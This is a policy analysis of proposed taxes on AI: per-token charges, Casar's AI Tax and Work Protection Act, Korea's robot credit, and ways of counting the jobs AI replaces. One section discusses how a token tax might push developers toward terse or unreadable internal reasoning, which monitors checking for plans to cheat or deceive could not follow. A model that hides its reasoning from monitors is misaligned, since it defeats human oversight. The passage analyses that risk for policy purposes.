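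The Oxford design deals with foreign sellers better than Cuban's because it taxes tokens where the customer is. Many countries already make foreign companies collect VAT on digital services this way. A seller with no staff or assets in the country could still ignore the law, and a cloud company abroad would have no duty to audit that seller. Powerful governments might also retaliate, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs against several European countries that taxed digital services. *Position* suggests that groups of countries adopt token taxes together, since the European Union was large enough to pass its AI Act despite American opposition.

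Models that companies run themselves are harder to tax, because there is no sale and often no cloud provider. Cuban would exempt open-source models to avoid holding back innovation. The exemption makes the tax simpler but gives customers more reason to switch to models that developers can't monitor. The Oxford researchers would rather close this gap, and suggest studying an international registry of advanced chips and hardware that reports how owners use them. Luckey warned that a token tax would lead the government to track all AI use. Cuban's exemption for local models makes that less likely, but the registry would be a step toward it.

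Some companies could avoid the tax more easily than others. The AI Daily Brief argues that large companies could negotiate discounts or run their own models, while smaller ones would pay in full and experiment less. To address the general worry about innovation, *Position* proposes exempting small companies and delaying the tax until AI has transformed the economy. That would protect small AI developers, but small companies that only use AI would rely on the exemption for business customers, which neither Cuban nor Steyer proposed.

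### Reasoning that monitors can read

A fixed charge per token would also tax the reasoning a model writes out. A person or a second model can read that reasoning and may notice a plan to cheat or deceive. The charge would give developers more reason to train models to reason briefly, and those models might drop steps or develop a shorthand that monitors couldn't follow. This is an inference from the incentives, since no experiment has tested what a token tax would do to a model's reasoning.

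Cuban's rate would add only slight pressure to shorten the best models' reasoning. If all 8,200 tokens in the debugging example cost $40 per million, the answer costs about 33 cents and the tax adds 0.4 cents. Developers already have a much stronger reason to shorten reasoning, since they pay for the chips that produce it. A monitor may also find a clear paragraph easier to check than twenty rambling pages, so shorter reasoning isn't always worse for monitoring.

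The greater risk is that developers would replace written reasoning with a kind no one can read. Researchers have built models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers, without turning each step into text. Both kinds take computing power, so the cost of chips discourages both, but a token tax would fall only on written reasoning. Even a small tax would favor unreadable reasoning, and a large one, such as $10 per million tokens, could make it considerably cheaper than the written kind. A tax on electricity or revenue wouldn't have this effect, and neither would a percentage of the customer's bill, as long as the developer charged the same for the answer either way.

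### The cost of testing

Thorough elicitation uses many tokens. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 tasks, with 100 attempts at each and 50,000 tokens of output per attempt. Those 5 billion tokens would cost $200,000 at Fable 5.2's output price, and a charge of 50 cents per million tokens would add $2,500. If the model also reread 50 billion cached tokens, these would add $10,000 to the price and $25,000 to the tax. The total tax would be about 13 percent of the pre-tax cost of the tests, enough to make an evaluator on a fixed budget cut some attempts.

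MPT Solutions argues that per-token billing already leads engineers to cut back on evaluations, because they see a cost each time they check the model's work. This is one practitioner's view, not a measurement, but a per-token tax would add to the same incentive.

The law could tax only the tokens a company sells or all the tokens it processes. If it taxes only sales, a developer can test its own models untaxed, but an outside evaluator who buys access pays the charge, even though outsiders have less reason to hide a bad result. The Oxford design exempts business customers, which avoids this problem if the exemption includes universities and nonprofit groups. A tax on all processing would make the developer's own tests more expensive too.

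Exempting evaluations from the charge would invite the same mislabeling as exempting safety research. A developer might show two versions of a model to millions of customers and record which answers they prefer, which is both a test of the model and ordinary business. An auditor couldn't distinguish evaluations from ordinary use by token counts alone, and checking the conversations would mean reading customers' private messages.

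Lawmakers could limit the exemption to evaluators approved by a public body and give each developer a fixed allowance of untaxed tokens for its own tests. An allowance of 100 billion tokens a year would cost the government at most $50,000 per developer at Cuban's rate, so a developer could gain little by mislabeling other work as testing. The allowance would cover almost two rounds of the 55-billion-token test. For further tests, a developer would have to pay the tax or persuade an approved evaluator to run them.

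## The AI Tax and Work Protection Act: a percentage of sales that rises with unemployment

A percentage tax on AI sales avoids several problems of a fixed charge per token, because it shrinks as prices drop and doesn't fall hardest on the cheapest models. The most detailed American proposal of this kind is H.R. 10044, which Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced with fellow House Democrats Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs on August 6, 2026. It would tax large AI companies at a rate that rises with unemployment and use the revenue to pay for public jobs.

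U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) records that the bill went to the House education and tax committees. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a legislation tracker's summary, lists no votes and one more cosponsor, Ro Khanna, who joined on August 20. Like Sanders's bill, the House bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

The revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, modeled on the agency that employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. The administration would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits, which would hire people for at least 30 hours a week in areas such as child care and construction. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training.

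### Amodei's 3 percent and Casar's first plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a similar tax in 2025 when speaking to Axios, according to The AI Daily Brief. The government would take 3 percent of what AI companies earn when people use their models. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the money would be "redistributed in some way". He called the tax a "reasonable solution to the problem", although it was against his economic interest. When Fortune asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the taxes now before Congress, neither replied.

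In May 2026, *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) proposed measuring the computing power used to train and run models as well as the number of tokens, so that companies couldn't escape the tax by manipulating token counts. By August, revenue had replaced computing power, and the value of tokens had replaced their number. This makes the tax easier to collect, since companies already record revenue in their accounts, but it drops the part that would have fallen on training. A developer that spent $1 billion training a model and never sold it would have owed tax under the May plan but would have no sales to tax under the bill.

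### The larger of two calculations

The bill covers companies that develop large foundation models, sell access to them or modify them, PRIA reports. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses.) Some research and nonprofit uses are exempt. While unemployment is at or below 5 percent, a company would owe:

tax = 3% × R or 2% × V, whichever is larger

R is the company's revenue from AI, and V is the fair market value of its tokens. The token calculation gives the larger figure only when V is more than one and a half times R. For a company with $10 billion in AI revenue and tokens worth $12 billion, the revenue calculation gives $300 million and the token calculation gives $240 million, so the company would pay $300 million. Its tokens would affect the tax only if they were worth more than $15 billion.

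In TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar says the two calculations are meant to stop companies from lowering their tax by redefining a token. They are hardly necessary for that, because redefining a token wouldn't change the total value of a company's tokens.

The token calculation is more useful against a company that disguises its AI revenue. Suppose the company with $10 billion in sales sells its AI as part of an office software package and reports only $2 billion of those sales as AI revenue. Three percent of that is $60 million, but the company would still owe $240 million on its tokens. The disguise would therefore save it $60 million, rather than the $240 million it would save without the token calculation.

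R also includes certain sales between related companies. Without that rule, a developer could sell $1 billion of AI services to a sister company for $1 million, and the sister company could use them in products the tax doesn't cover. The tax office would have to decide what the services were worth, and governments and multinational companies have fought over such valuations for decades. Published token prices should make AI services easier to value than patents or brands.

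A company owes a tax on revenue regardless of its costs. If prices stay the same, a 3 percent tax would take 6 percent of the profit of a developer that keeps $50 of every $100 in sales, and 60 percent of the profit of a reseller that keeps $5. A company running at a loss would also owe the tax. Casar considers this an advantage over a tax on profits, because employers may fire workers before AI companies make a profit.

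Like other taxes on inputs, this one could also accumulate along a supply chain (Cato Institute, 2026). A developer could owe tax on the tokens it sells to an app company, and the app company could then owe tax on the AI service it builds with them.

When DealBook told Casar that economists prefer corporate taxes, he replied that AI sales would grow along with unemployment, whereas profits might have nothing to do with AI. That is a fair argument against relying on corporate taxes, but it doesn't justify taxing the same service twice. The bill could tax AI sales and avoid this double taxation by giving a credit for tax already paid, as a VAT does.

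### Tokens that nobody buys

Whether the bill would tax safety testing depends on which tokens count toward V. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes these as tokens companies "sell", which would exclude a developer's own tests. PRIA describes them as tokens "processed", which would include tests, internal research and answers to free chatbot users.

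The bill's official title refers to "token usage", which is closer to PRIA's description. The bill's rule for open-weight models is also closer. According to Casar's office, a company that runs such a model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. A company that runs the model only for itself has no AI revenue, so the tax can apply to it only by counting tokens that nobody buys. The broader reading therefore seems more likely, though this doesn't prove that a developer's test tokens count too.

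Even on that reading, many developers would pay nothing extra for testing. The company with $10 billion in sales and $12 billion of customers' tokens could run tests worth $3 billion before V reached $15 billion. After that, each dollar of tokens would add 2 cents to its tax. The 55-billion-token evaluation described earlier, worth $210,000 at Fable 5.2's prices, would add at most $4,200, compared with $27,500 under Cuban's fixed charge. An outside evaluator who bought the same tokens might pay up to $6,300 more, unless the research exemption applied.

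The broader reading would matter more to a company that has many free users or uses its own models heavily. If the same company gave away or used another $6 billion of tokens, V would be $18 billion and the tax would rise from $300 million to $360 million. The company would also have to value tokens from models it had never released, which have no market price.

Discounts raise a similar problem even if only sold tokens count. A subscriber who pays $200 a month and uses $8,000 of tokens at list prices would add $6 to the revenue calculation and $160 to the token calculation. The developer would argue that $200 is the fair market value because the customer agreed to pay it. For a company that sells mostly subscriptions, this dispute could affect the tax owed more than the rate does.

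A developer would owe the same tax on a dollar of sales regardless of how its models scored on tests, so the tax would give it no direct reason to test less or hide the results. The tax would also include no discount for safety spending.

The rule for open-weight models would collect little from each company. If a bank ran a trillion tokens a year through a downloaded model, and similar tokens sold for 50 cents per million, the tokens would be worth $500,000 and the tax would be $10,000, too little to change the bank's plans. But someone would have to decide whether the model had reduced workforce costs, and that dispute could easily cost more than the tax, because a reduction is hard to establish if the bank dismissed nobody and only left some jobs unfilled.

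### The tax break for automation

Casar's office says the bill would save jobs by "helping to cancel out the tax break" companies get when they automate work. At 3 percent, the tax would offset only a little of that break. An American employer pays 7.65 percent of an $80,000 salary in payroll tax, or $6,120. If the employer replaces that worker with $20,000 of AI services, and the AI company passes on the whole tax, the employer pays $600 instead and still saves $5,520 across the two taxes.

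Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent surcharge on tokens in April 2026. The AI Daily Brief describes this as roughly matching what employers pay in payroll taxes. The rates are indeed similar, but the amounts are not:

| Tax rate on AI services | Tax if the AI costs $20,000 | Tax if the AI costs $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (H.R. 10044 at low unemployment) | $600 | $2,400 |
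| 10% (Weinberg) | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| 30.6% | $6,120 | $24,480 |

A tax set as a percentage of the AI's price raises little when the AI is much cheaper than the worker, which is also when employers have the most reason to switch. No single rate could offset the payroll tax in every case. A rate of 30.6 percent would offset it for $20,000 of AI services, but that is four times the rate needed for services that cost as much as the worker.

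The size of the tax break is in dispute. Companies can deduct wages as well as AI purchases as business expenses, so the deduction doesn't favor AI services over workers. OnLabor, a labor law blog, contrasts the deduction for AI purchases with the payroll tax that companies owe on wages, but many economists think employers recover much of that tax by paying lower wages. To the extent that they do, the tax doesn't make workers more expensive to hire, and the advantage to machines is smaller than $6,120.

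Other estimates include income taxes and cover machines that companies buy for themselves. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who estimate the effective tax rate at around 25 percent on labor and 5 percent on equipment and software. Michel doubts these figures and points to criticism of the methods behind them. If they are even roughly right, a 3 percent tax on AI sales would close only a small part of the gap.

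Cutting the payroll tax would reduce the bias more directly, but the government depends on the money. Payroll taxes raise $1.8 trillion, and a 3 percent tax on AI sales could replace that only if those sales reached $60 trillion, about twice the size of the US economy.

### When the rate goes up

The bill's tax rate depends on U-4, an unemployment measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The official rate counts people without jobs who have looked for work in the past four weeks. U-4 adds "discouraged" workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. These workers usually add a few tenths of a percentage point. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts the official rate at 4.0 percent, so the lowest tax rates would apply today. The tax would begin a year after the bill became law.

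When U-4 rises above 5 percent, formulas in the bill raise both the 2 percent and the 3 percent rates. For illustration, if each extra point of U-4 added one point to the 3 percent tax on revenue, that tax would reach 8 percent when U-4 reached 10 percent.

Tying the tax rate to unemployment works as insurance for the federal budget. If AI caused mass unemployment, AI sales would probably be growing as revenue from taxes on wages fell, so the higher rate would apply to a larger base. Congress also wouldn't have to pass another law in the middle of a crisis.

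The insurance might still be too small. One percent of the American labor force is about 1.7 million people, and employing them at $60,000 each would cost $102 billion a year. A 3 percent tax would raise that much only if annual AI sales reached $3.4 trillion.

The tax rate would also fall as the jobs program succeeded, because the people it hired would no longer count as unemployed. Suppose AI sales are $1 trillion and U-4 would be 9 percent without the program. Under the illustrative formula, and ignoring any wider effects on the economy, U-4 would settle at about 8.4 percent. The tax rate would then be 6.4 percent, which would raise $64 billion, enough to pay for just over a million jobs. If hiring pushed unemployment any lower, revenue would drop and the program would have to lay people off.

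In his May article, Casar set a more ambitious goal: creating jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. The model was the Universal Service Fund, which collects money from telephone companies to subsidize service for poorer households. Regulators adjust its rate every quarter to raise whatever the fund needs. A rate set that way could in principle keep unemployment from rising at all, but it could also climb steeply. The fund's rate rose from about 6 percent in 2000 to about 36 percent at the start of 2025 as the telephone revenue it draws on shrank.

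A trigger based on unemployment raises the tax whether or not AI caused the job losses. Unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 after a financial crisis and nearly 15 percent in 2020 because of the pandemic. In a similar recession, AI companies would lose customers and face a higher tax rate. Under the illustrative formula, a company whose sales fell from $10 billion to $8 billion while U-4 rose to 10 percent would see its tax rise from $300 million to $640 million. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, a term that might cover a pandemic but probably not an ordinary recession.

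The damage might be limited, because the government would spend the money on wages, which the people it hired would then spend. But the companies paying for those jobs might have had nothing to do with the recession. The computer scientist Serena Booth, who supports the bill, argues that it will "raise little revenue" if predictions of mass job losses are wrong, but that would hold only until the next recession raised unemployment and the tax rate with it.

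The trigger could also miss harm from AI. U-4 doesn't rise when people accept lower pay, work fewer hours or move from permanent jobs to temporary ones. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study these effects, but none of them would change the tax rate.

The trigger also wouldn't give any one company much reason to protect jobs. Suppose an AI company with $10 billion in revenue could earn another $3.4 billion by selling services that replace 170,000 workers. If none of those workers found other jobs, unemployment would rise by a tenth of a point, and the tax rate would rise by the same amount under the illustrative formula. The higher rate would cost the company about $13 million. Its competitors would also pay the higher rate, even though they had sold none of the services.

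### Acting before unemployment rises

The Tax Foundation finds no evidence so far of massive disruption and calls it misguided to design policy now on the assumption that such disruption is imminent. Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon warn a tax specifically on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope". They would rather change how the government taxes capital in general.

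Casar would rather prepare for a jobs crisis that never comes than face one unprepared. The low starting rate is a reasonable compromise between his position and the Tax Foundation's. It would let the Treasury settle disputes over token values and related companies while little money was at stake. A starting rate of zero would address the Tax Foundation's objection more fully, but it would leave those disputes until the government urgently needed the revenue.

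Critics also warn that the tax would slow the adoption of AI and help China. Casar accepts the slowdown as "a feature as much as a bug" because it would give workers more time to adapt, and he rejects competition with China as a race to the bottom for workers in both countries. But adding $600 to a $20,000 purchase would give workers very little extra time. The tax would noticeably slow adoption only if unemployment had already driven the rate much higher.

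Other Democrats would tie spending, but not the tax rate, to unemployment. Asianet Newsable's *AI Tax Coming?* reports that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has drafted two separate bills. One would put a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue. For a profitable company paying the 21 percent corporate tax rate, a 3 percent non-deductible tax would cost as much as a 3.8 percent deductible one. The other bill would start an automatic government response once unemployment had stayed above 5.5 percent for two consecutive quarters, so one bad month wouldn't trigger it.

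In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed taxes on AI and digital advertising to fund worker programs and higher unemployment benefits. According to Bramwell's *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), only the largest technology companies would pay. Wyden introduced a bill in October to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

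Keeping the tax steady while spending rises suits an ordinary recession better, because the government can borrow for a year or two and repay the money when people return to work. If employment falls permanently, a higher tax rate makes more sense than borrowing. Congress could combine the two approaches by raising spending as soon as unemployment rose, but raising the tax only if unemployment stayed high for several years while AI sales kept growing.

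## Taxing the replacement of workers

Casar's bill would tax AI sales whether or not the AI replaced anyone. A more direct tax would fall on the replacement itself. The closest real example is South Korea, which reduced a tax credit for robots and other automated equipment in 2018. Newspapers called this the first robot tax, although the change only made a subsidy less generous.

### South Korea's smaller tax credit

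Since 2002, Korean companies that bought automated equipment had been able to subtract part of its price from their tax bills. Until 2017 the credit was 7 percent of the price for small companies, 5 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones. The reform kept the rate for small companies but cut it to 3 percent for medium-sized companies and 1 percent for large ones. A medium-sized company that bought $100,000 of robots paid $2,000 more tax as a result. On an average Korean-made robot, which cost about $22,000, the difference was $440.

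Because small companies kept the full credit, economists could compare them with companies that lost part of it. Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, made this comparison with four co-authors, using data from 2014 to 2021. They matched affected companies with unaffected ones of similar size, age and industry, then compared how much each group changed after 2018. Some companies lost part of the credit while others of similar size kept it all, because Korean law doesn't count a company as small if it belongs to a large business group. The economists had no record of which companies bought robots, so they measured investment in all fixed assets. They had only industry totals for robots, which they compared with Japan's.

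After the reform, Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots a year relative to Japanese ones. Affected companies' annual investment fell by about 3 percent of their total assets relative to the comparison group. The effect on jobs was much less clear:

| Companies that lost part of the credit | Estimated change in employees | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.0% | −1.3% to +5.3% |
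| With easier access to money | +4.3% | about 0% to +8.6% |
| Short of money | +1.9% | −3.6% to +7.4% |

An earlier abstract by Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (2025), reported that affected companies increased employment. The 2026 version limits that finding to companies with easier access to money. Those companies' spending on staff hardly changed, which suggests that they mainly hired low-paid workers. But the ranges in the table overlap so much that the difference between companies with easier and harder access to money could easily be due to chance. A separate study by Kang, Lee and Quach, which Braun summarizes, found that employment rose 3.8 percent at companies with revenue of 50 to 200 billion won, while earnings per worker fell.

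The drop in investment looks too large for the credit alone to explain. The reform raised the after-credit price of a robot by about 2 percent, so a 30 percent fall in installations would mean that each 1 percent increase in price reduced purchases by about 15 percent. Only about a quarter of large companies claimed the credit. If they accounted for the whole drop, their investment would have fallen by about 11 percent of assets, but the average company in the sample invested only 6 percent of assets. Other policies probably contributed. Korea's new government also cut research credits for large companies and reduced a credit for safety equipment by the same two percentage points. Companies may have expected further cuts. A similar robot tax elsewhere might have a much smaller effect without those other changes.

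The study also doesn't show whether Korea gained jobs overall, because affected companies may have hired people away from unaffected ones. Korea had about 1,000 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2021, seven times the world average, so the robots that companies decided not to buy may have been unusually poor investments. Consistent with this, sales and profits rose at the affected companies that had easier access to money.

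Evidence from Japan points the other way on jobs. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that a Japanese tax credit led companies to adopt more robots. Employment didn't fall immediately after adoption, and it rose along with sales one to three years later. A company that automates may win business, possibly from its rivals, and hire more people. Neither country's experience settles what a tax on AI software would do to jobs.

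### When layoffs cost other companies their customers

One common argument for a robot tax is that people who lose their jobs buy less, which hurts every business. *Don't tax the robot* (2025), an opinion article in The Korea Times, calls this argument "as simple as it is wrong". *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which the argument is right under certain conditions.

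Suppose a worker earns $100,000 and AI can do the job for $30,000, so the employer saves $70,000 by switching. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through other work or benefits, and would have spent half of the $70,000 not recovered on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35,000 in sales. If seven equal companies share the market, the employer loses only $5,000 of those sales, and its six rivals lose the other $30,000.

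Some jobs are harder to automate than others. Suppose the cost of installing the AI rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100,000 for the hardest. Each company gains $65,000 from a replacement before paying that cost, so it automates 65 percent of its jobs. If the seven companies acted together, they would count the full $35,000 in lost sales from each replacement and stop at 35 percent, as a monopoly would. Automating 35 percent of jobs would add $6,125 to profit for each job in the original workforce, compared with only $1,625 at 65 percent. Yet no company would hold back alone, because it would still lose sales from its rivals' layoffs without saving on its own payroll. With a very large number of companies, the share rises to 70 percent, twice the level that is best for them jointly.

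The tax that corrects this equals the sales each replacement costs other companies:

tax per job = λ × (1 − η) × w × (1 − 1/N)

Here w is the worker's pay, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, η is the share of lost pay they recover, and N is the number of companies. The tax is positive only if η is below 1, meaning that displaced workers end up poorer. If they find better-paid jobs, automation increases demand for every company's products and the tax becomes a subsidy.

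| Share of lost pay recovered | Tax per job, with seven companies |
|---|---|
| None | $42,857 |
| 30% | $30,000 |
| 70% | $12,857 |
| 100% | $0 |
| 120% | Subsidy of $8,571 |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that other policies don't solve this problem. A 50 percent tax on profit halves the gain from each replacement, but any replacement that was profitable before the tax is still profitable. A basic income supports everyone's spending equally, so it doesn't change an employer's choice. Giving workers a share of profits helps, but not enough. A voluntary agreement to limit layoffs fails because each company gains by breaking it. A tax on AI sales makes each replacement more expensive, but at the 3 percent rate in Casar's bill it would add only $900 to the $30,000 of AI services.

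The model leaves out some important benefits of automation. In its basic version, companies produce the same quantity of goods however many people they dismiss, so weaker demand lowers prices rather than leaving goods unsold. The model counts the lower prices as a loss to companies but doesn't count the gain to their customers. It also assumes at first that company owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax that assumption and still find too much automation. Outside the model, though, a central bank could respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates. The mechanism is plausible if layoffs come quickly, but $30,000 is probably too high a tax even if the example's other figures are right.

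The revenue could pay for retraining, which, if successful, would raise η and reduce the tax needed. In Leddy's *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*, Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC says the federal government has a long history of large retraining programs, "none of it very good".

### Changing what companies invent

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas take the technology as given, whereas Korinek and Stiglitz (2025), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask how a government could influence which technologies companies develop.

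Suppose a developer could build a system that replaces accountants, for a profit of $12 million, or one that helps each accountant serve more clients, for a profit of $11 million. The developer would choose the first. A $2 million tax on the profit from replacement would reverse the choice. The economy would give up $1 million of profit, and the accountants would keep their jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that the value of such steering depends on how well an invention complements labor, how much labor goes into the products it affects, and how well off the affected workers are.

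The case for steering what developers build depends mainly on direct help for displaced workers being expensive. If a government could move money from winners to losers at no cost, it should let developers build whatever is most profitable and share the proceeds. If each dollar of help costs $1.50 in taxes and lost output, preventing some of the losses may be cheaper. As technology makes labor less valuable, the case for steering grows at first, then weakens as inventions can no longer do much to raise wages. Direct support then becomes the better policy.

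AI makes this kind of steering difficult because the same model can assist workers in one office and replace them in another. A tax on all AI sales would fall on both uses, while a tax on replacement alone would have to depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer may not know. The tax would also have to last, since a developer that expected Congress to repeal it in two years would have little reason to change a five-year research program. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument gives a reason to favor some technologies over others, but it does not provide a tax rate that a government could adopt today.

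### When manual work pays better

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka argue in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) that a government should subsidize AI at first and tax it later. They model two kinds of worker, cognitive and manual, and assume that more AI always lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay. In the model, the government wants to help whichever group earns less, but it can see only what people earn, not what they could earn.

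Suppose cognitive workers can earn $50 an hour and manual workers $25. A manual worker who works 2,000 hours a year earns $50,000. If the government supports people at that income, a cognitive worker could earn the same amount in 1,000 hours, take the support and enjoy the free time. The government has to limit its support to prevent this. If AI lowers cognitive pay to $40, the cognitive worker would need 1,250 hours to earn $50,000. The argument for subsidizing AI is that lower cognitive pay makes it less attractive to cut hours and claim the support, so the government can be more generous.

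Now suppose AI has lowered cognitive pay to $20 an hour, below the manual rate of $25. The government wants to support cognitive workers, who earn $40,000 in 2,000 hours. A manual worker could earn that in 1,600 hours. If AI lowers cognitive pay further, to $15, cognitive workers earn $30,000 in the same 2,000 hours, and a manual worker could earn that in only 1,200. More AI now makes it harder to help the poorer group, so the government should tax it. This is an exception to the production efficiency theorem.

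Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. In their mathematics, however, it comes only once manual workers have become the better-off group, so that the government has to worry about manual workers claiming help meant for cognitive workers.

The model gives no tax rates, and adding a basic income doesn't change its conclusions. They do, however, depend on AI hurting cognitive workers more than manual ones. In their later survey of redistributive policies, Growiec and colleagues suggest that a shortage of robots may protect manual workers for a while, since manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work. If robots later replaced manual workers too, this reason for taxing AI could disappear just as both groups were losing their incomes.

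### A tax rate that follows wages

Nobody yet knows whether AI will mainly replace workers or make them more valuable. In July 2026, Choi and Connell argued in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* that this uncertainty makes any fixed tax or subsidy dangerous. They extended a leading model of automation and found that a policy designed for either outcome does large damage under the other, for example when a tax designed for AI that replaces workers is applied to AI that helps them.

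One proposal would tax automation when real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) fall and subsidize it when they rise. Of the policies compared, only this one made people better off in both cases. The proposal would first remove the tax system's existing bias between machines and workers, then add a national sales tax on AI use. An independent body would adjust the rate, which could be negative, unlike the rate in Casar's bill.

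Average wages can be a misleading basis for setting an AI tax. Suppose 50 people earn $20 an hour and 50 earn $40, so the average is $30. If AI replaces 25 of the lower-paid workers, the average rises to $33.33, although nobody has received a raise. A tax rate tied to the average would then subsidize the AI that replaced them. Similarly, average hourly pay in the United States jumped in April 2020 because restaurants and shops had laid off so many low-paid workers. When inflation outpaced wages in 2021 and 2022, the same rule could have taxed AI for a fall in real wages that it didn't cause.

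The independent body could avoid the first error by following the same people over time and counting those who lost their pay altogether. To avoid the second, it would have to estimate how much of the change came from AI. Choi and Connell's alternative, which ties the rate to unemployment caused by AI, needs a similar estimate. A rough estimate might be good enough for a tax that adjusts slowly across the whole economy, but a tax on each job replaced would need a figure for every company.

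### Counting the jobs that AI replaced

The easiest job losses to count are those that companies blame on AI. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers typically lay off or discharge.

The count depends on what employers disclose. An executive may blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales, because investors like to hear about efficiency. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The true number could be higher or lower. A tax would give every company a reason to report fewer AI layoffs. At $30,000 per job, the 208,000 layoffs in Goldman's count would produce $6.2 billion if companies still attributed them to AI. But a company about to dismiss 1,000 people could save $30 million by attributing the layoffs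 to a reorganization instead.

Even an honest company might not know which of its job cuts were due to AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. A tax office would have to work out how many of those jobs Block would have kept without AI. Suppose falling sales would have led a company to dismiss 300 people, and AI allowed it to dismiss 500. AI replaced 200 of them, but the personnel files wouldn't show which 200.

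Many lost jobs never appear as layoffs. If a company's sales grow by half while its workforce stays at 500, it might have hired another 250 people without AI, or it might never have grown so much. The OECD describes a survey in which 95.5 percent of Korean firms reported no workforce changes in the departments or teams that adopted AI. It also finds some evidence that older kinds of AI were associated with slower growth in permanent full-time jobs between 2018 and 2023, especially in manufacturing. Both findings can be true if some companies hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. The OECD found no such slowdown for generative AI, although those systems have improved greatly since 2023.

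New companies are the hardest case for a tax on layoffs. A startup with 20 employees and AI might do the same work as an older competitor with 200, without having dismissed anyone. The older company would owe tax if it cut its staff to match, while the startup would owe nothing. The older company might respond by closing a department and buying the service from the startup. It might also become more reluctant to hire, since it could be taxed for later laying off any new employee.

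A government could tax companies that have few workers relative to their sales, without having to determine what caused any job losses. But an oil refinery has fewer workers per dollar of sales than a restaurant, so each industry would need its own standard. A company that improved its management or bought better trucks would also pay more tax, even if it used no AI.

Korea listed the equipment that qualified for its tax credit, including robot controllers and automatic warehouses, so officials never had to determine whether a machine had replaced anyone. The list worked partly because companies wanted the credit and had a reason to provide evidence that their equipment qualified. Under a tax, they would argue that their machines were not robots. A list would also be much less useful for AI software, because one subscription can help some employees and replace others.

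The government must also decide whether new jobs count against lost ones. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, which is more than all the layoffs it counted. That gain matters if the tax is meant to protect total employment, but it does little to help a dismissed customer service worker who can't become an electrician.

### Asking employers to report

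Some lawmakers want better figures before they decide on a tax. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and to report positions they had decided not to fill. Like the tax bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

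Counting unfilled positions would cover some job losses that a list of layoffs leaves out. It would still miss jobs that a company never planned because its managers expected AI to do the work, and it would still depend on each employer's view of the cause. New York State has asked about AI and automation on its notices of mass layoffs since March 2025, and hardly any employer cited either in the first year. That may mean AI caused few of those layoffs, or that companies saw no advantage in admitting it.

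Employers would have less reason to hide the truth if their answers couldn't raise their taxes. American law already prevents statistical agencies from giving a company's confidential survey answers to the tax office. An agency could combine those answers with payroll records, which show hiring and pay without relying on employers' explanations. It could then compare similar companies that adopted AI at different times, as economists did with the Korean credit. This would produce an estimate for an industry, but it wouldn't determine how much tax each company owes.

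Attaching the reporting rule to a tax would make the reports less reliable, because each layoff a company attributed to AI could cost it money. Lawmakers might still be tempted to combine them, because the rule could look easier to pass as part of a tax bill. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster in the Senate.

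### What developers would hide, and what the tax would miss

A tax on replacement would probably fall on employers, but it would also affect what developers publish. A developer that advertised a product as a replacement for a customer service team would be giving the tax office evidence against its own customers. It could sell the same product as an "assistant" instead. Its contracts might also forbid customers from discussing how many jobs they had cut.

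Research on AI's economic effects could suffer as well. OpenAI's GDPval test compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, and Anthropic's Economic Index sorts uses of its models into those that automate a task and those that help a person do it. Governments need this kind of information to prepare for job losses. If they also used it to decide which products to tax, developers would have a reason to choose easier comparisons, classify more uses as helping a person, or stop publishing. No government has tried such a tax, so this prediction rests only on the incentives. Tests for dangerous abilities would face less of this pressure, because a high score on a test of biological weapons knowledge wouldn't show that a model had replaced anyone.

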